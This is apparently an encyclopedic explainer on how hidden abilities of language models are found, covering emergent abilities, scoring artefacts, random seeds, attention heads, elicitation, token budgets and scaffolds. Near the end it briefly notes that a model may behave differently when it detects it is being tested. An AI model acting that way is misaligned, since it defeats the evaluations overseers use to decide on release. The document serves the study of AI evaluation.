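# Hidden abilities of AI models and the difficulty of measuring general intelligence

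## What does it mean for an AI model to have an ability that no one has seen?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. These programs run chatbots such as ChatGPT. They can translate, write software and solve mathematical problems, but nobody programmed them to do each of these things, so developers and users find out what a model can do largely by trying it. Quite often, somebody finds an ability that earlier trials missed. It is also difficult to sum up all the findings in one number, such as an IQ score, as psychologists know from a century of testing people.

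### How a model comes by its abilities

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, by the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, describes how a language model works. A small separate program, the tokenizer, splits the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A mathematical function at the core of the model takes this list of tokens and returns a score for every token in its vocabulary. Another procedure converts the scores into probabilities and picks one token, usually with some randomness. That token goes at the end of the list, and the cycle repeats. The text that a user supplies at the start is called the prompt, and it may contain a question, instructions, a long document or a few worked examples.

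The function's behaviour depends on its parameters, billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers that start out random. During pre-training, developers run the model on a vast body of text, much of it from the internet, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In post-training, developers may train the model further on examples from a particular field, reward outputs that people prefer, or reward solutions in mathematics and programming that a computer can check for correctness. Many then add a scaffold, software that gives the finished model tools, memory and repeated attempts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues,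 2026) calls this a "harness".

Training a model to predict text does not require a list of abilities for it to learn. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains that abilities arise anyway because text on the internet contains the products of human thought, such as political argument and mathematical reasoning. A model that gets better at predicting this text also gets better at modelling those products. For example, a model can complete "58 plus 67 equals" from memory if the sum appears in its training text. If it doesn't, the best way to predict the next token is to add the numbers.

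The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University describes this from the programmer's perspective in an explainer on emergence. Programmers choose the learning procedure, but nobody enters facts such as that apples grow on trees. A new model's abilities are, in CSET's words, "discovered, not designed". Nobody can simply read them off the finished parameters, which still look like random numbers.

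Researchers usually discover a model's abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) analyzes a well-known one called GSM8K, which was designed to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its tasks are school math word problems with short answers, and a model earns credit only when its answer exactly matches the stored one. A benchmark of this sort can reveal only abilities that someone thought to test, and only in the form in which they tested them.

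### Ability and performance

Performance is what a system does on a given occasion, while ability (or capability) is what it can do under some way of asking. Following the linguist Noam Chomsky, cognitive scientists draw much the same distinction between performance and "competence", because behaviour can be a poor guide to what someone knows. For instance, infants drop their favourite toys, and *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) suggests that they do so because they have poor control of their hands, not because they don't know that unsupported objects fall. When researchers staged puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated in mid-air, infants stared longer at the floating ones, as if surprised.

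*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes two tests that Hu and Frank compared to find out whether language models are sensitive to grammar. In one, the researchers gave the model the sentences "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and asked which was better. In the other, they measured the probability that the model assigned to each sentence and counted a success if the grammatical one scored higher. The second test often gave better results. Answering a question about grammar takes a skill beyond sensitivity to grammar, so a model can be sensitive to grammar and still fail the first test.

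Harding and Sharadin use the distinction to define a capability. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task when it "tried". The quotation marks are there to avoid suggesting that the model has a will. The definition concerns general abilities, in the sense that "Jian can hit a home run" may be true even if Jian misses the next pitch. *Just aware enough* (2026) picks out three features of this account: reliability, the gap between competence and performance, and the requirement that success not be a coincidence.

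Harding and Sharadin count only the core function as the model, and treat the tokenizer, the procedure for picking tokens and any scaffold as background conditions. On this view, the same model can fail under some conditions and succeed under others without changing internally. It has an unseen ability if it would reliably succeed under conditions that nobody has yet set up, just as a lump of sugar is soluble before anyone drops it into water. It is hard to decide which conditions are fair. Allowing a prompt that contains the answer would make every ability claim trivially true. Further training is a harder case because it changes the parameters and so, by their definition, produces a different model.

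### Why success and failure carry different weight

A model has an ability if at least one fair way of asking brings it out, so one clear success is enough to show that the ability exists. Showing that a model lacks an ability is harder, because the claim covers every fair way of asking, including those that nobody has tried. CSET therefore warns that evaluations can generally show that a capability is present but not that it is absent. For example, if one wording in a hundred brings out an ability, a tester who tries a hundred wordings at random will miss it with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, and the wordings a tester thinks of are hardly a random sample.

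A model can also succeed at a task without having the ability being tested. It may have seen the answer in its training data, or it may have guessed. A blind guess on a question with four options is right a quarter of the time, though ten right guesses in a row would happen less than once in a million attempts. When a model writes a long computer program that solves a new problem, both explanations are unlikely, so a single success is strong evidence that the model has the ability, though not that it can repeat the success reliably.

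*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists more possible causes of failure: accidental instability in the output, ambiguous wording, and errors in the software that extracts the answer. Other failures come from the tokenizer, because a model receives tokens where a human reader sees letters. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that we can infer from a model's failure that it lacks an ability only if no other explanation of the failure is equally good. Millière and Rathkopf call ignoring other explanations "auxiliary oversight". They observe that researchers readily doubt whether a language model's success reflects competence, but much more rarely whether its failure reflects incompetence.

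Researchers can disagree about why a model failed a particular test. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or surpassed the average person on puzzles of the form "ABC becomes ABE; what does MNO become?". Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, saw the models' scores fall, and concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting positions in the alphabet, which those models did badly without a tool for running code. If they are right, the models failed because they counted badly. To find out, researchers can remove the suspected obstacle and test again.

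Sometimes a failure persists even after testers remove a likely obstacle. Chimpanzees raised among people do not learn to speak, but their vocal tracts may be to blame, so researchers taught a chimpanzee named Nim sign language instead. Nim picked up some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Firestone takes this failure as evidence that the ability is missing. The difference between success and failure as evidence is therefore one of degree. Failures can add up to good evidence that an ability is absent, but only after testers have dealt with the likely obstacles. Language models have many of these, and researchers are still finding more.

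### Two meanings of "emergent"

Writers on AI often call unexpected abilities "emergent", a word with two easily confused meanings. The older one comes from the study of complex systems. According to CSET, a system shows emergence if its overall behavior is hard to predict from its parts. Ant colonies and market prices are standard examples. In this sense, everything a neural network learns is emergent, because people design only its simple structure and training algorithm.

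*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives a stricter version of the older meaning. Under its definition, a system shows emergence only if it has a new, shorter description that still predicts its behaviour. For example, physicists can describe a fluid by its total mass and pressure without tracking the position of every molecule. The definition does not require an abrupt change.

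The narrower meaning of "emergent" spread with a 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues, who called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Three-digit addition is the usual example. CSET notes that suddenness is also central to the claim, though the short definition leaves it out. Other researchers have disputed that the abilities appear suddenly. Krakauer and colleagues would reserve the word for cases where researchers can also identify new, compressed representations inside the network. Their objection is reasonable as a point about scientific usage, but the narrower meaning is now established.

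An ability that is emergent in the narrow sense is not necessarily hidden. Testers may find it on the first day and be surprised only by the contrast with smaller models. An ability can also grow smoothly and predictably with model size and still go unnoticed because nobody asked for it in the right way.

### Measuring what cannot be observed

A tape measure can measure a person's height directly, but psychologists have to infer traits like intelligence and mathematical reasoning from behaviour on a test. They call such traits constructs.

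Reliability concerns consistency. Would the same test-taker get about the same score again? Classical test theory, the statistical framework behind many psychological tests, writes an observed score *X* as the sum of a true score *T* and an error *E* that is unrelated to it:

*X* = *T* + *E*, reliability = Var(*T*) / Var(*X*).

Var stands for variance, a measure of how widely scores spread across test-takers. A reliability of 0.9 means that 90 per cent of the variance in scores reflects stable differences among test-takers and the rest is noise. Language models add more noise. Bengio and colleagues report that they can give inconsistent outputs even to identical inputs, and Kearns cites studies in which paraphrasing a question or changing the names in an arithmetic problem shifted scores drastically. Benchmark makers have been slow to account for this noise. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445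 language-model benchmarks and found that only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The true score *T* is only the average that a test-taker would reach over many repetitions of the same test. Whether it reflects the intended trait depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Harding and Sharadin imagine that someone named Kevin claims he can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. A sensible test would show him some of each. A test with Yuan dynasty vases might be perfectly reliable, giving the same score every time, but it would be evidence for or against his claim only to the extent that Yuan and Ming vases are alike.

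Benchmarks are often meant to measure traits that have no agreed definition. Of the benchmarks in the review that defined their target, nearly half used a contested definition. Only 53 per cent of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, meaning evidence that the benchmark measures the trait it is meant to measure.

### Two claims about AI models

The first claim to examine is that as models grow, they gain abilities that users and standard tests do not reveal. For a user, the harm from a hidden ability may be small and constant, since one request fails and the person never asks for that kind of help again. Researchers who take scores at face value will underrate a model and misjudge the pace of progress. Governments have more at stake. Bengio and colleagues note that companies and governments base highly consequential decisions about releasing models partly on evaluations.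 If an evaluation misses a dangerous ability, the model is released with it. If the developer has published the parameters for anyone to download, nobody can recall them.

The second claim is that no single score captures an AI's general intelligence. Current models succeed at some hard tasks and fail at some simple ones, and two models with the same average may differ in almost everything a user cares about. However, scores on different tests tend to rise together, which suggests a general factor that one number could summarise. A user who wants help with a tax return needs to know whether a higher-ranked model will be better at that task. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that it will. The paper reports that models with higher scores on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles often treated as a test of intelligence, did not always do better on LMArena, where people vote for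 the answers they prefer.

Researchers want a common scale to track progress over time, and a poor one can misdirect their work. A single number appeals to governments because rules can refer to it, for instance by requiring safety measures above a certain level. Governments need such aids because they are making consequential decisions "under great uncertainty", as the UN (2026) put it when its scientific panel on AI published its first report in July. But an average over many skills can stay moderate while one dangerous skill is already high, and it can include only the performances that someone managed to elicit.

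## Do new abilities appear suddenly as models grow?

The debate over emergent abilities began with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). The paper collected test results for five families of models, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and plotted each model's score against the computation used to train it. On many tests, bigger models do steadily better. Wei and colleagues focused on the exceptions, where small and medium-sized models all scored at about the level of random guessing and scores rose sharply past a certain size. They called this a phase transition, a term from physics for changes such as water turning to ice.

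Arithmetic was the best-known exception. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. Scores for unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian jumped at about the same sizes. MMLU tests models with multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, including history, law and mathematics. Models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than chance on it, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

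Such a curve can mislead people, as it did with Word in Context, a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it even at its largest size, 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause, and suggested building a different kind of model. Google then trained PaLM, which had much the same design but 540 billion parameters, and it beat chance.

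Wei and colleagues thought the model size at which an ability appears could vary. They wrote that better training data might bring an ability out in a smaller model. For example, their table shows that Gopher needed 280 billion parameters to beat chance on MMLU, but Chinchilla did it with 70 billion after a similar amount of training computation.

### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

Developers track a model's progress with a number called the loss. At each point in a text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It is zero if the model gave that token a probability of 1, and it grows as the probability shrinks. Averaged over a large body of text, the loss falls smoothly and predictably as models get bigger. Researchers call this pattern a scaling law.

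If the loss falls smoothly, why do some scores jump? Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, blamed the way researchers score the answers. Their argument starts with a scaling law for a model with *N* parameters, where *c* is a positive constant and *α* a negative one:

loss per token = (*N*/*c*)^*α*, so the probability of a correct token is *p* = exp(−(*N*/*c*)^*α*).

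Suppose that an answer is *L* tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. If the tokens are independent of one another, the model gets the whole answer right with probability *p*^*L*. The expected number of wrong tokens is *L*(1 − *p*), which changes in direct proportion to *p*. For an answer of ten tokens, the numbers are:

| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token | Wrong tokens, on average | Chance that the whole answer is right |
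|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |

Between the first row and the second, the model gets three more tokens right in every ten, but its score rises by only 11 points. Between the second and the third, it gets only one and a half more right in every ten, but its score rises by 49 points. Someone who saw only the last column would think the ability had appeared suddenly. A short test can make the change look even more sudden. A model that is right once in a thousand attempts has about a 90 per cent chance of failing every question on a 100-question test, in which case the graph will show zero.

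Schaeffer and colleagues admit that the tokens in an answer are not really independent, so they checked the argument on real models. They had four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they gave credit only for perfect answers, scores on the longer answers jumped as the models grew. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, which is roughly the number of token changes needed to correct an answer, the improvement became smooth. They also went back to the strict rule with more test questions and found that even the smallest model was right more often than chance.

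Multiple-choice tests can produce a jump in another way. A model usually gets full credit if it gives the right option the highest probability, and no credit otherwise. A model that gives the right option 30 per cent and a wrong one 35 therefore scores zero, while a slightly better model that reverses the two figures scores full marks. Schaeffer and colleagues found tasks on which LaMDA's scores had jumped under this rule. The jumps disappeared when they rescored the tasks with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the correct answer. They also surveyed BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, and found that over 92 per cent of its claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, multiple-choice grading and exact match. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tasks with no jump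 also used those rules. The rescoring is better evidence because the model's outputs stay the same.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They measured the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks and found that it improved even among small models whose scores were flat. But they thought a lack of partial credit could be only part of the explanation, because scores also jumped on classification tasks, which have no long answer to get partly right. The multiple-choice argument answers this objection. Their other objection, that knowing the loss is improving isn't enough to predict the model size at which the score will jump, is harder to answer.

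To forecast a jump from the table above, a developer has to know which task to measure and how *p* will change on that task, and can't learn either from the average loss over all text. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) therefore went too far when it concluded from the mirage paper, in a heading, that "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". The jump is also real in a sense, even if the scoring rule produces it, because a strict score may be the one that matters, as it is for an accountant who can't use a sum with one wrong digit.

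Some jumps also remain when the scoring rule is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) describes tests of models at many points during training, on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese. Scores stayed flat until the model's loss fell below a certain level, after which they rose. The same turning point appeared when the researchers used the Brier score or the probability of the correct option, neither of which has a built-in threshold.

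### Training the same model hundreds of times

Graphs of ability against size usually show one training run for each size, but training involves chance. A number called the random seed fixes the parameters' starting values and the order in which the model receives its training data, so a different seed produces a different model. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested how much the seed matters by training small models repeatedly, changing only the seed.

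The researchers used two simple tasks. In one, the model trained on adding numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. In the other, it learned to count through sequences of up to 30 numbers and then had to count through sequences of 60. At each model size, they trained 200 models on addition and 250 on counting. On the counting task, scores rose steadily with model size for one random seed, but stayed low and then jumped for another. Someone who trained only one series of models could therefore have found either pattern.

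The reason is that at many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that did well on the longer problems and one that did badly. As size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. For example, the chance of success might be 20 per cent at one size, 50 per cent at the next and 80 per cent at a third. A researcher who trains one model at each size then has a 64 per cent chance of seeing the smallest fail and the largest succeed, and would probably report that as a breakthrough. A researcher who trains hundreds of models at each size will see the average rise steadily.

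Zhao and colleagues tested whether strict scoring had produced the two groups by replacing exact match with a continuous measure. For each answer they took the loss on its worst token, then averaged over all the answers. The models still fell into two groups. This is a serious problem for the view that jumps come only from scoring rules, because a smooth measure should spread the models out if they differ only by small degrees.

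Size still matters in these experiments, but differently from how the 2022 graphs suggest. Models with a single layer learned to count almost perfectly at the lengths they had trained on, but none could count further, however wide the layer was. On addition, successful models appeared suddenly once the networks had three layers. Each task seems to have a minimum model size, but it can be well below the size at which most training runs succeed, so a single failed run is poor evidence that a model is too small.

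Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost far too much, so Zhao and colleagues started with an existing one, the half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba. They replaced the parameters in its last attention layer and its output layer with random ones, then trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each proportion of MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5 per cent of the training data, most of the models scored near zero. At 10 per cent, they split into two groups, one near zero and the other at or above 25 per cent, which is the score for guessing among four options. Above 20 per cent, all 80 models scored around or above the guessing level. A version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters reliably reached that level with the 10 per cent mixture.

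The two groups remained when the researchers measured the loss on MMLU, and a statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution (*p* < 0.001). The loss on the training text, by contrast, had one smooth peak. The models that scored near zero on MMLU did worse than guessing because they failed to give a valid answer in the multiple-choice format. Many of the successful ones had learned little more than the format, so this experiment shows less about knowledge than the name MMLU might suggest. Some of the jumps on MMLU in earlier work may also have come from models learning the format. That would fit Hu and Frank's finding that models can be sensitive to grammar and still fail when asked a question about it.

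A third experiment helps explain why models fall into groups. Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?". Two rules fit all the training examples: move the first auxiliary verb, or move the main one. Only the second is correct for a sentence like "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Most models with six layers got every such sentence right, and some got every one wrong. Models with three layers mostly scored around 70 per cent because they applied neither rule consistently. The six-layer models usually learned one rule or the other completely, and which one they learned partly depended on chance.

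### What changes inside the model

Schaeffer and colleagues allowed that some jumps might be genuine and encouraged researchers to look for them inside models, as *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) points out. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues did so in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), using Pythia, a set of language models whose developers saved copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, throughout training.

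Pythia models are transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models. They contain many attention heads, which are components that carry information from one token to another. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, then passes on a mixture of their information in proportion to the weights.

The researchers studied models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds per size and 154 checkpoints per run. In one task, the model had to copy a string. The prompt contained the numbers from 1 to 9, then the same sequence without its last number, and the model had to supply the 9. The researchers counted the ability as present if 9 was the model's most probable next token at the end of training. If it was, they used binary search to find when the ability first appeared. They tested a checkpoint in the middle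 of training, then one in the middle of the earlier or later half depending on the result, and so on. This takes about eight tests instead of 154, but it works only if a model never loses the ability once it has it, which they confirmed.

Some of the smaller models never learned to copy the string, but all ten models with 160 million parameters did, as did all ten with 410 million. When they learned it varied widely between seeds, but on average bigger models learned it earlier. This pattern links jumps during training to the jumps between model sizes that Wei and colleagues described. If small models learn a skill late or not at all, a comparison of finished models will show the skill only in the larger ones.

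Baherwani and colleagues also plotted the probability that a model gave to the correct token. This measure is continuous, so a scoring threshold cannot make it jump. The probability stayed very low for much of training, then rose steeply between two consecutive checkpoints. Most checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so the rise took less than one per cent of the run.

To find out what had changed, the researchers compared the checkpoint just before the jump with the one just after it:

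1. They gave the later checkpoint the prompt and recorded the attention weights in each of its heads.
2. They gave the earlier checkpoint the same prompt, but replaced one head's weights with those from the later checkpoint. They repeated this for every head and noted how much each replacement raised the probability of the correct token.
3. They picked the 16 heads with the largest effect, leaving out heads that had merely shifted their attention towards the first token, and replaced the weights in all of them at once.

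The earlier checkpoint now performed almost as well as the later one. Two of the heads had changed in a way that is easy to interpret. Before the jump, they spread their attention roughly evenly. Afterwards, one attended to the previous token and the other to the token the model needed to copy. Together, heads like these can find the earlier 8 and copy whatever came after it, and the model needed both heads.

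So the earlier checkpoint could already do much of the remaining work, but its heads were taking information from the wrong places. An ordinary user could not have brought the ability out this way, since nobody can set attention weights by typing a prompt. The results were similar for three other tasks: repeating a word from earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. One weakness is that the researchers chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt they then used to test them. They partly addressed this by comparing the important heads across different prompts for the copying task in the largest models, where the sets overlapped nearly five times as much as random sets would.

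Baherwani and colleagues studied why models suddenly learn which inputs to attend to by training small transformers on an artificial task in which the right attention pattern was known. The model received 16 random bits and had to produce 16 new ones, each of which depended on whether three particular input bits added up to an odd or an even number. Any two of those three bits give no information about the answer without the third, so finding only two doesn't lower the loss. The loss stayed level for long periods and dropped sharply each time the model found the inputs for another output bit. When the researchers nudged the attention weights towards the right inputs, the model learned the task smoothly and almost at once. More attention heads also helped, perhaps because each head is another chance to find the right pattern.

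A model can make internal progress before its abilities suddenly improve. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), models gradually built up useful internal features while still performing badly, then suddenly mastered the whole task. A researcher who could recognise those features might have predicted the jump.

### How abrupt gains add up to a smooth curve

Models can learn many things abruptly while the overall loss falls smoothly, because the loss is an average over a huge variety of text. If a model learned a thousand equally common skills, each in an instant but at a different time, each would account for only a thousandth of the total improvement, and the curve would look smooth.

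Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this idea into a theory that predicts the shape of the curve. They suppose that a model's knowledge consists of separate pieces, which they call quanta, and that it has either learned a piece or not. It learns the most frequently useful pieces first. If the *k*-th most useful piece helps with a share of the text proportional to *k*^−(*α*+1), where *α* is now a positive number, then the loss that remains after *n* pieces comes from all the pieces still missing. Adding up their shares gives

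*L*(*n*) − *L*(∞) ∝ *n*^−*α*,

where *L*(∞) is the loss of a model that has learned everything. This is a power law, the same kind of curve that researchers find when they plot loss against model size. With *α* = 0.4, for example, a model that learns ten times as many pieces cuts the avoidable part of its loss to about 40 per cent of what it was.

Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at a different time for each, while the overall loss followed a smooth power law. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) measured the effect with 64 similar subtasks. The drop in the average loss was 22.6 times as spread out as the typical drop on a single subtask.

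The pattern is less clear in ordinary language. Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens of text. On some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, but on most it fell at several. The researchers suggest that predicting a token in the larger group takes several skills, each of which the model learns abruptly. That may be right, but gradual learning would produce the same loss curves.

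Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, found a way to separate skills that contribute to the same answer. Training moves a model's parameters in many directions at once, and their method calculates how much of the change in loss on each example comes from movement in each direction. In a model learning to add three-digit numbers, grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves revealed the positions of the digits but not the skill of carrying a digit, which appeared only when they used separate curves for each direction. They also found interpretable groups in a model trained on English.

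Bigger models may end up with more of these skills because they retain more of what they learn about rare tasks. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) added new tasks to the training text of OLMo language models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters, and controlled how often each task appeared. Only the larger models learned the rare and complex tasks. In simpler experiments, small models learned a little from each example of a rare task, but training on common tasks then overwrote it. Larger models had enough room to keep what they had learned until the task came up again. If this explanation is right, a small model may lack an ability even though its design could support it and its training data contained examples.

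### What survives of each side

Schaeffer and colleagues were right about many of the 2022 graphs. A flat line at zero is weak evidence that small models lack an ability, particularly when the answers are long and the test is short. Anyone who reports a sudden new ability should first check whether it still looks sudden with a continuous score and more questions. But their broader suggestion that emergent abilities may be a product of measurement has not held up. Zhao and colleagues and Baherwani and colleagues both found abrupt differences with continuous measures, and Baherwani's team could produce most of the change by altering a few attention heads.

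Wei and colleagues were right that larger models can do things that smaller ones cannot, and that a smooth overall loss does not show when a particular ability will appear. There is less support for the idea of a critical size. Above some minimum, a bigger model has a better chance of learning a skill and tends to learn it sooner, so the odds of success are easier to forecast than the result of any single run. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, also concludes that scoring rules explain some of the reported jumps but not all. It leaves open which of the remaining jumps reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

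Most of this evidence comes from small models and simple tasks. The largest Pythia model in the attention experiments had 410 million parameters, less than 1/400 the size of GPT-3. The hardest task in those experiments was picking the right name in a sentence. Baherwani and colleagues say their findings may not extend to larger models or more sophisticated abilities. Nobody has trained a leading model hundreds of times to see how often it learns to write good software.

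For long tasks, the older argument about scoring may matter more than attention patterns do. If a job has fifty steps that must all go right, a model that succeeds at 95 per cent of steps will finish the job about 8 per cent of the time, and one that succeeds at 99 per cent will finish it about 61 per cent of the time. The calculation is less exact for real models, which can sometimes notice and fix their mistakes. Even so, a modest and steady improvement in reliability could look to a user like a sudden new ability.

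## How much does what a model can do depend on how it is asked?

AI researchers use the term "elicitation" for bringing out a model's abilities. It can be as simple as adding a sentence to the prompt or as demanding as training the model further. It sometimes makes no difference, but it can enable a model to finish a job that would take an expert 20 hours.

### Wording, worked examples and room to reason

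In 2022, researchers usually got the best results from a model by putting worked examples of the task in the prompt. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, 2022) left out the examples and instead added "Let's think step by step" before each answer. Scores rose significantly on arithmetic, symbolic puzzles and logic problems such as keeping track of shuffled objects. The models had not changed, so they must already have been able to solve many of the problems they had been getting wrong.

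Worked examples also help by showing the model which task it faces. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all correct responses to "What is 2 + 2?". A single example shows which kind of response the user wants. *ELICIT* (2024) describes a way to store what a model extracts from such examples as lists of numbers and feed them back in later without lengthening the prompt. Across 20 tasks, this raised scores by an average of 11.4 per cent compared with asking without examples.

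Kojima's sentence works because it gets the model to write out intermediate steps, and the model can use each step as input for the next. A model does about the same amount of computation for every token, so it can't do much if it has to answer at once. Developers now train many models to reason at length before they answer, and the sentence matters less than it did.

Current models can do much less when they have to answer without writing out their reasoning. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks at which the model would succeed half the time. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates this horizon at about 3 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 when it writes no reasoning. With reasoning and tools, leading models succeed 80 per cent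 of the time on cybersecurity tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours, even on a fairly small budget, according to *More compute, more capability* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The tasks are different and the second figure also reflects the tools, so the gap does not measure the effect of reasoning alone.

### More computation and repeated attempts

Testers usually limit how many tokens a model may use on a task, because tokens cost money. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of raising this limit. They gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, released between May 2025 and March 2026, between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt on five benchmarks. When an attempt grew too long, the model summarized its earlier work and continued from the summary. It could submit up to 999 answers.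 In half of the attempts, the researchers told the model whether each answer was right, and in the other half only that the answer had been saved.

For most of the benchmarks, they calculated the score at a budget of *t* tokens as

*S*(*t*) = attempts that reached a correct answer within *t* tokens / all attempts.

The table shows average gains in percentage points, except for the larger-budget gain on HealthBench, which is in that benchmark's own points. The last column compares a model's first answer with the best of all its answers. The two kinds of gain overlap, so they can't be added to get a total.

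| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Budget tested | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| TerminalBench (work in a computer terminal) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
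| HealthBench (clinical reasoning) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because testers already use large budgets there. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on them by about 25 per cent. HealthBench's usual budget, by contrast, is tiny, yet a budget 600 times as large made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it rests on only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

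The gains from repeated answers need more caution, because an attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was right, while a user without the answer key has to choose one. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last answer, results fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25.2 points if the model was told when it was wrong and 9.3 if it wasn't. A programmer can often provide such feedback by running the code, but someone asking for medical advice usually can't provide it.

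Luck doesn't explain all of the improvement, though. In a separate analysis, the researchers counted a task as within a model's reach only if the model solved it in at least two independent attempts. By that stricter standard, newer models could solve more tasks on all six benchmarks, including a set of cybersecurity problems.

Larger token budgets matter most for long tasks. AISI found that models need more computation for tasks that take a skilled person longer, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. An expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated cyberattack, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. On AISI's shorter cybersecurity tasks, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the leading models' 80 per cent time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14.

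The token budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. Newer models make better use of extra tokens than older ones, so a small budget understates their abilities more. For models released over the past year, AISI's estimate of the trend in time horizons was about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

### Tools and scaffolds

A tool can remove an obstacle. For example, a model that counts badly may be able to count correctly by running code. The scaffold around the model also controls what the model sees and when it stops. One simple design, called ReAct, lets the model take an action, shows it the result, and repeats. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues studied scaffolds using data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares models on tasks that require many actions. They concluded that in some cases, asking which scaffold someone is using makes nearly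 as much sense as asking which model.

More elaborate scaffolding software doesn't always help. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) compared METR's own scaffolds, one of them a ReAct design, with two specialised programming products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Opus 4.5 did no better in Claude Code than in METR's scaffolds, and GPT-5 did no better in Codex. A bad scaffold may still hold a model back a long way, while a decent one may already bring out most of what the model can do.

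Even a tester who has dealt with all these obstacles may get an unrepresentative result, because a model may respond differently when it detects that it is being tested.

### Does further training reveal an ability or teach it?

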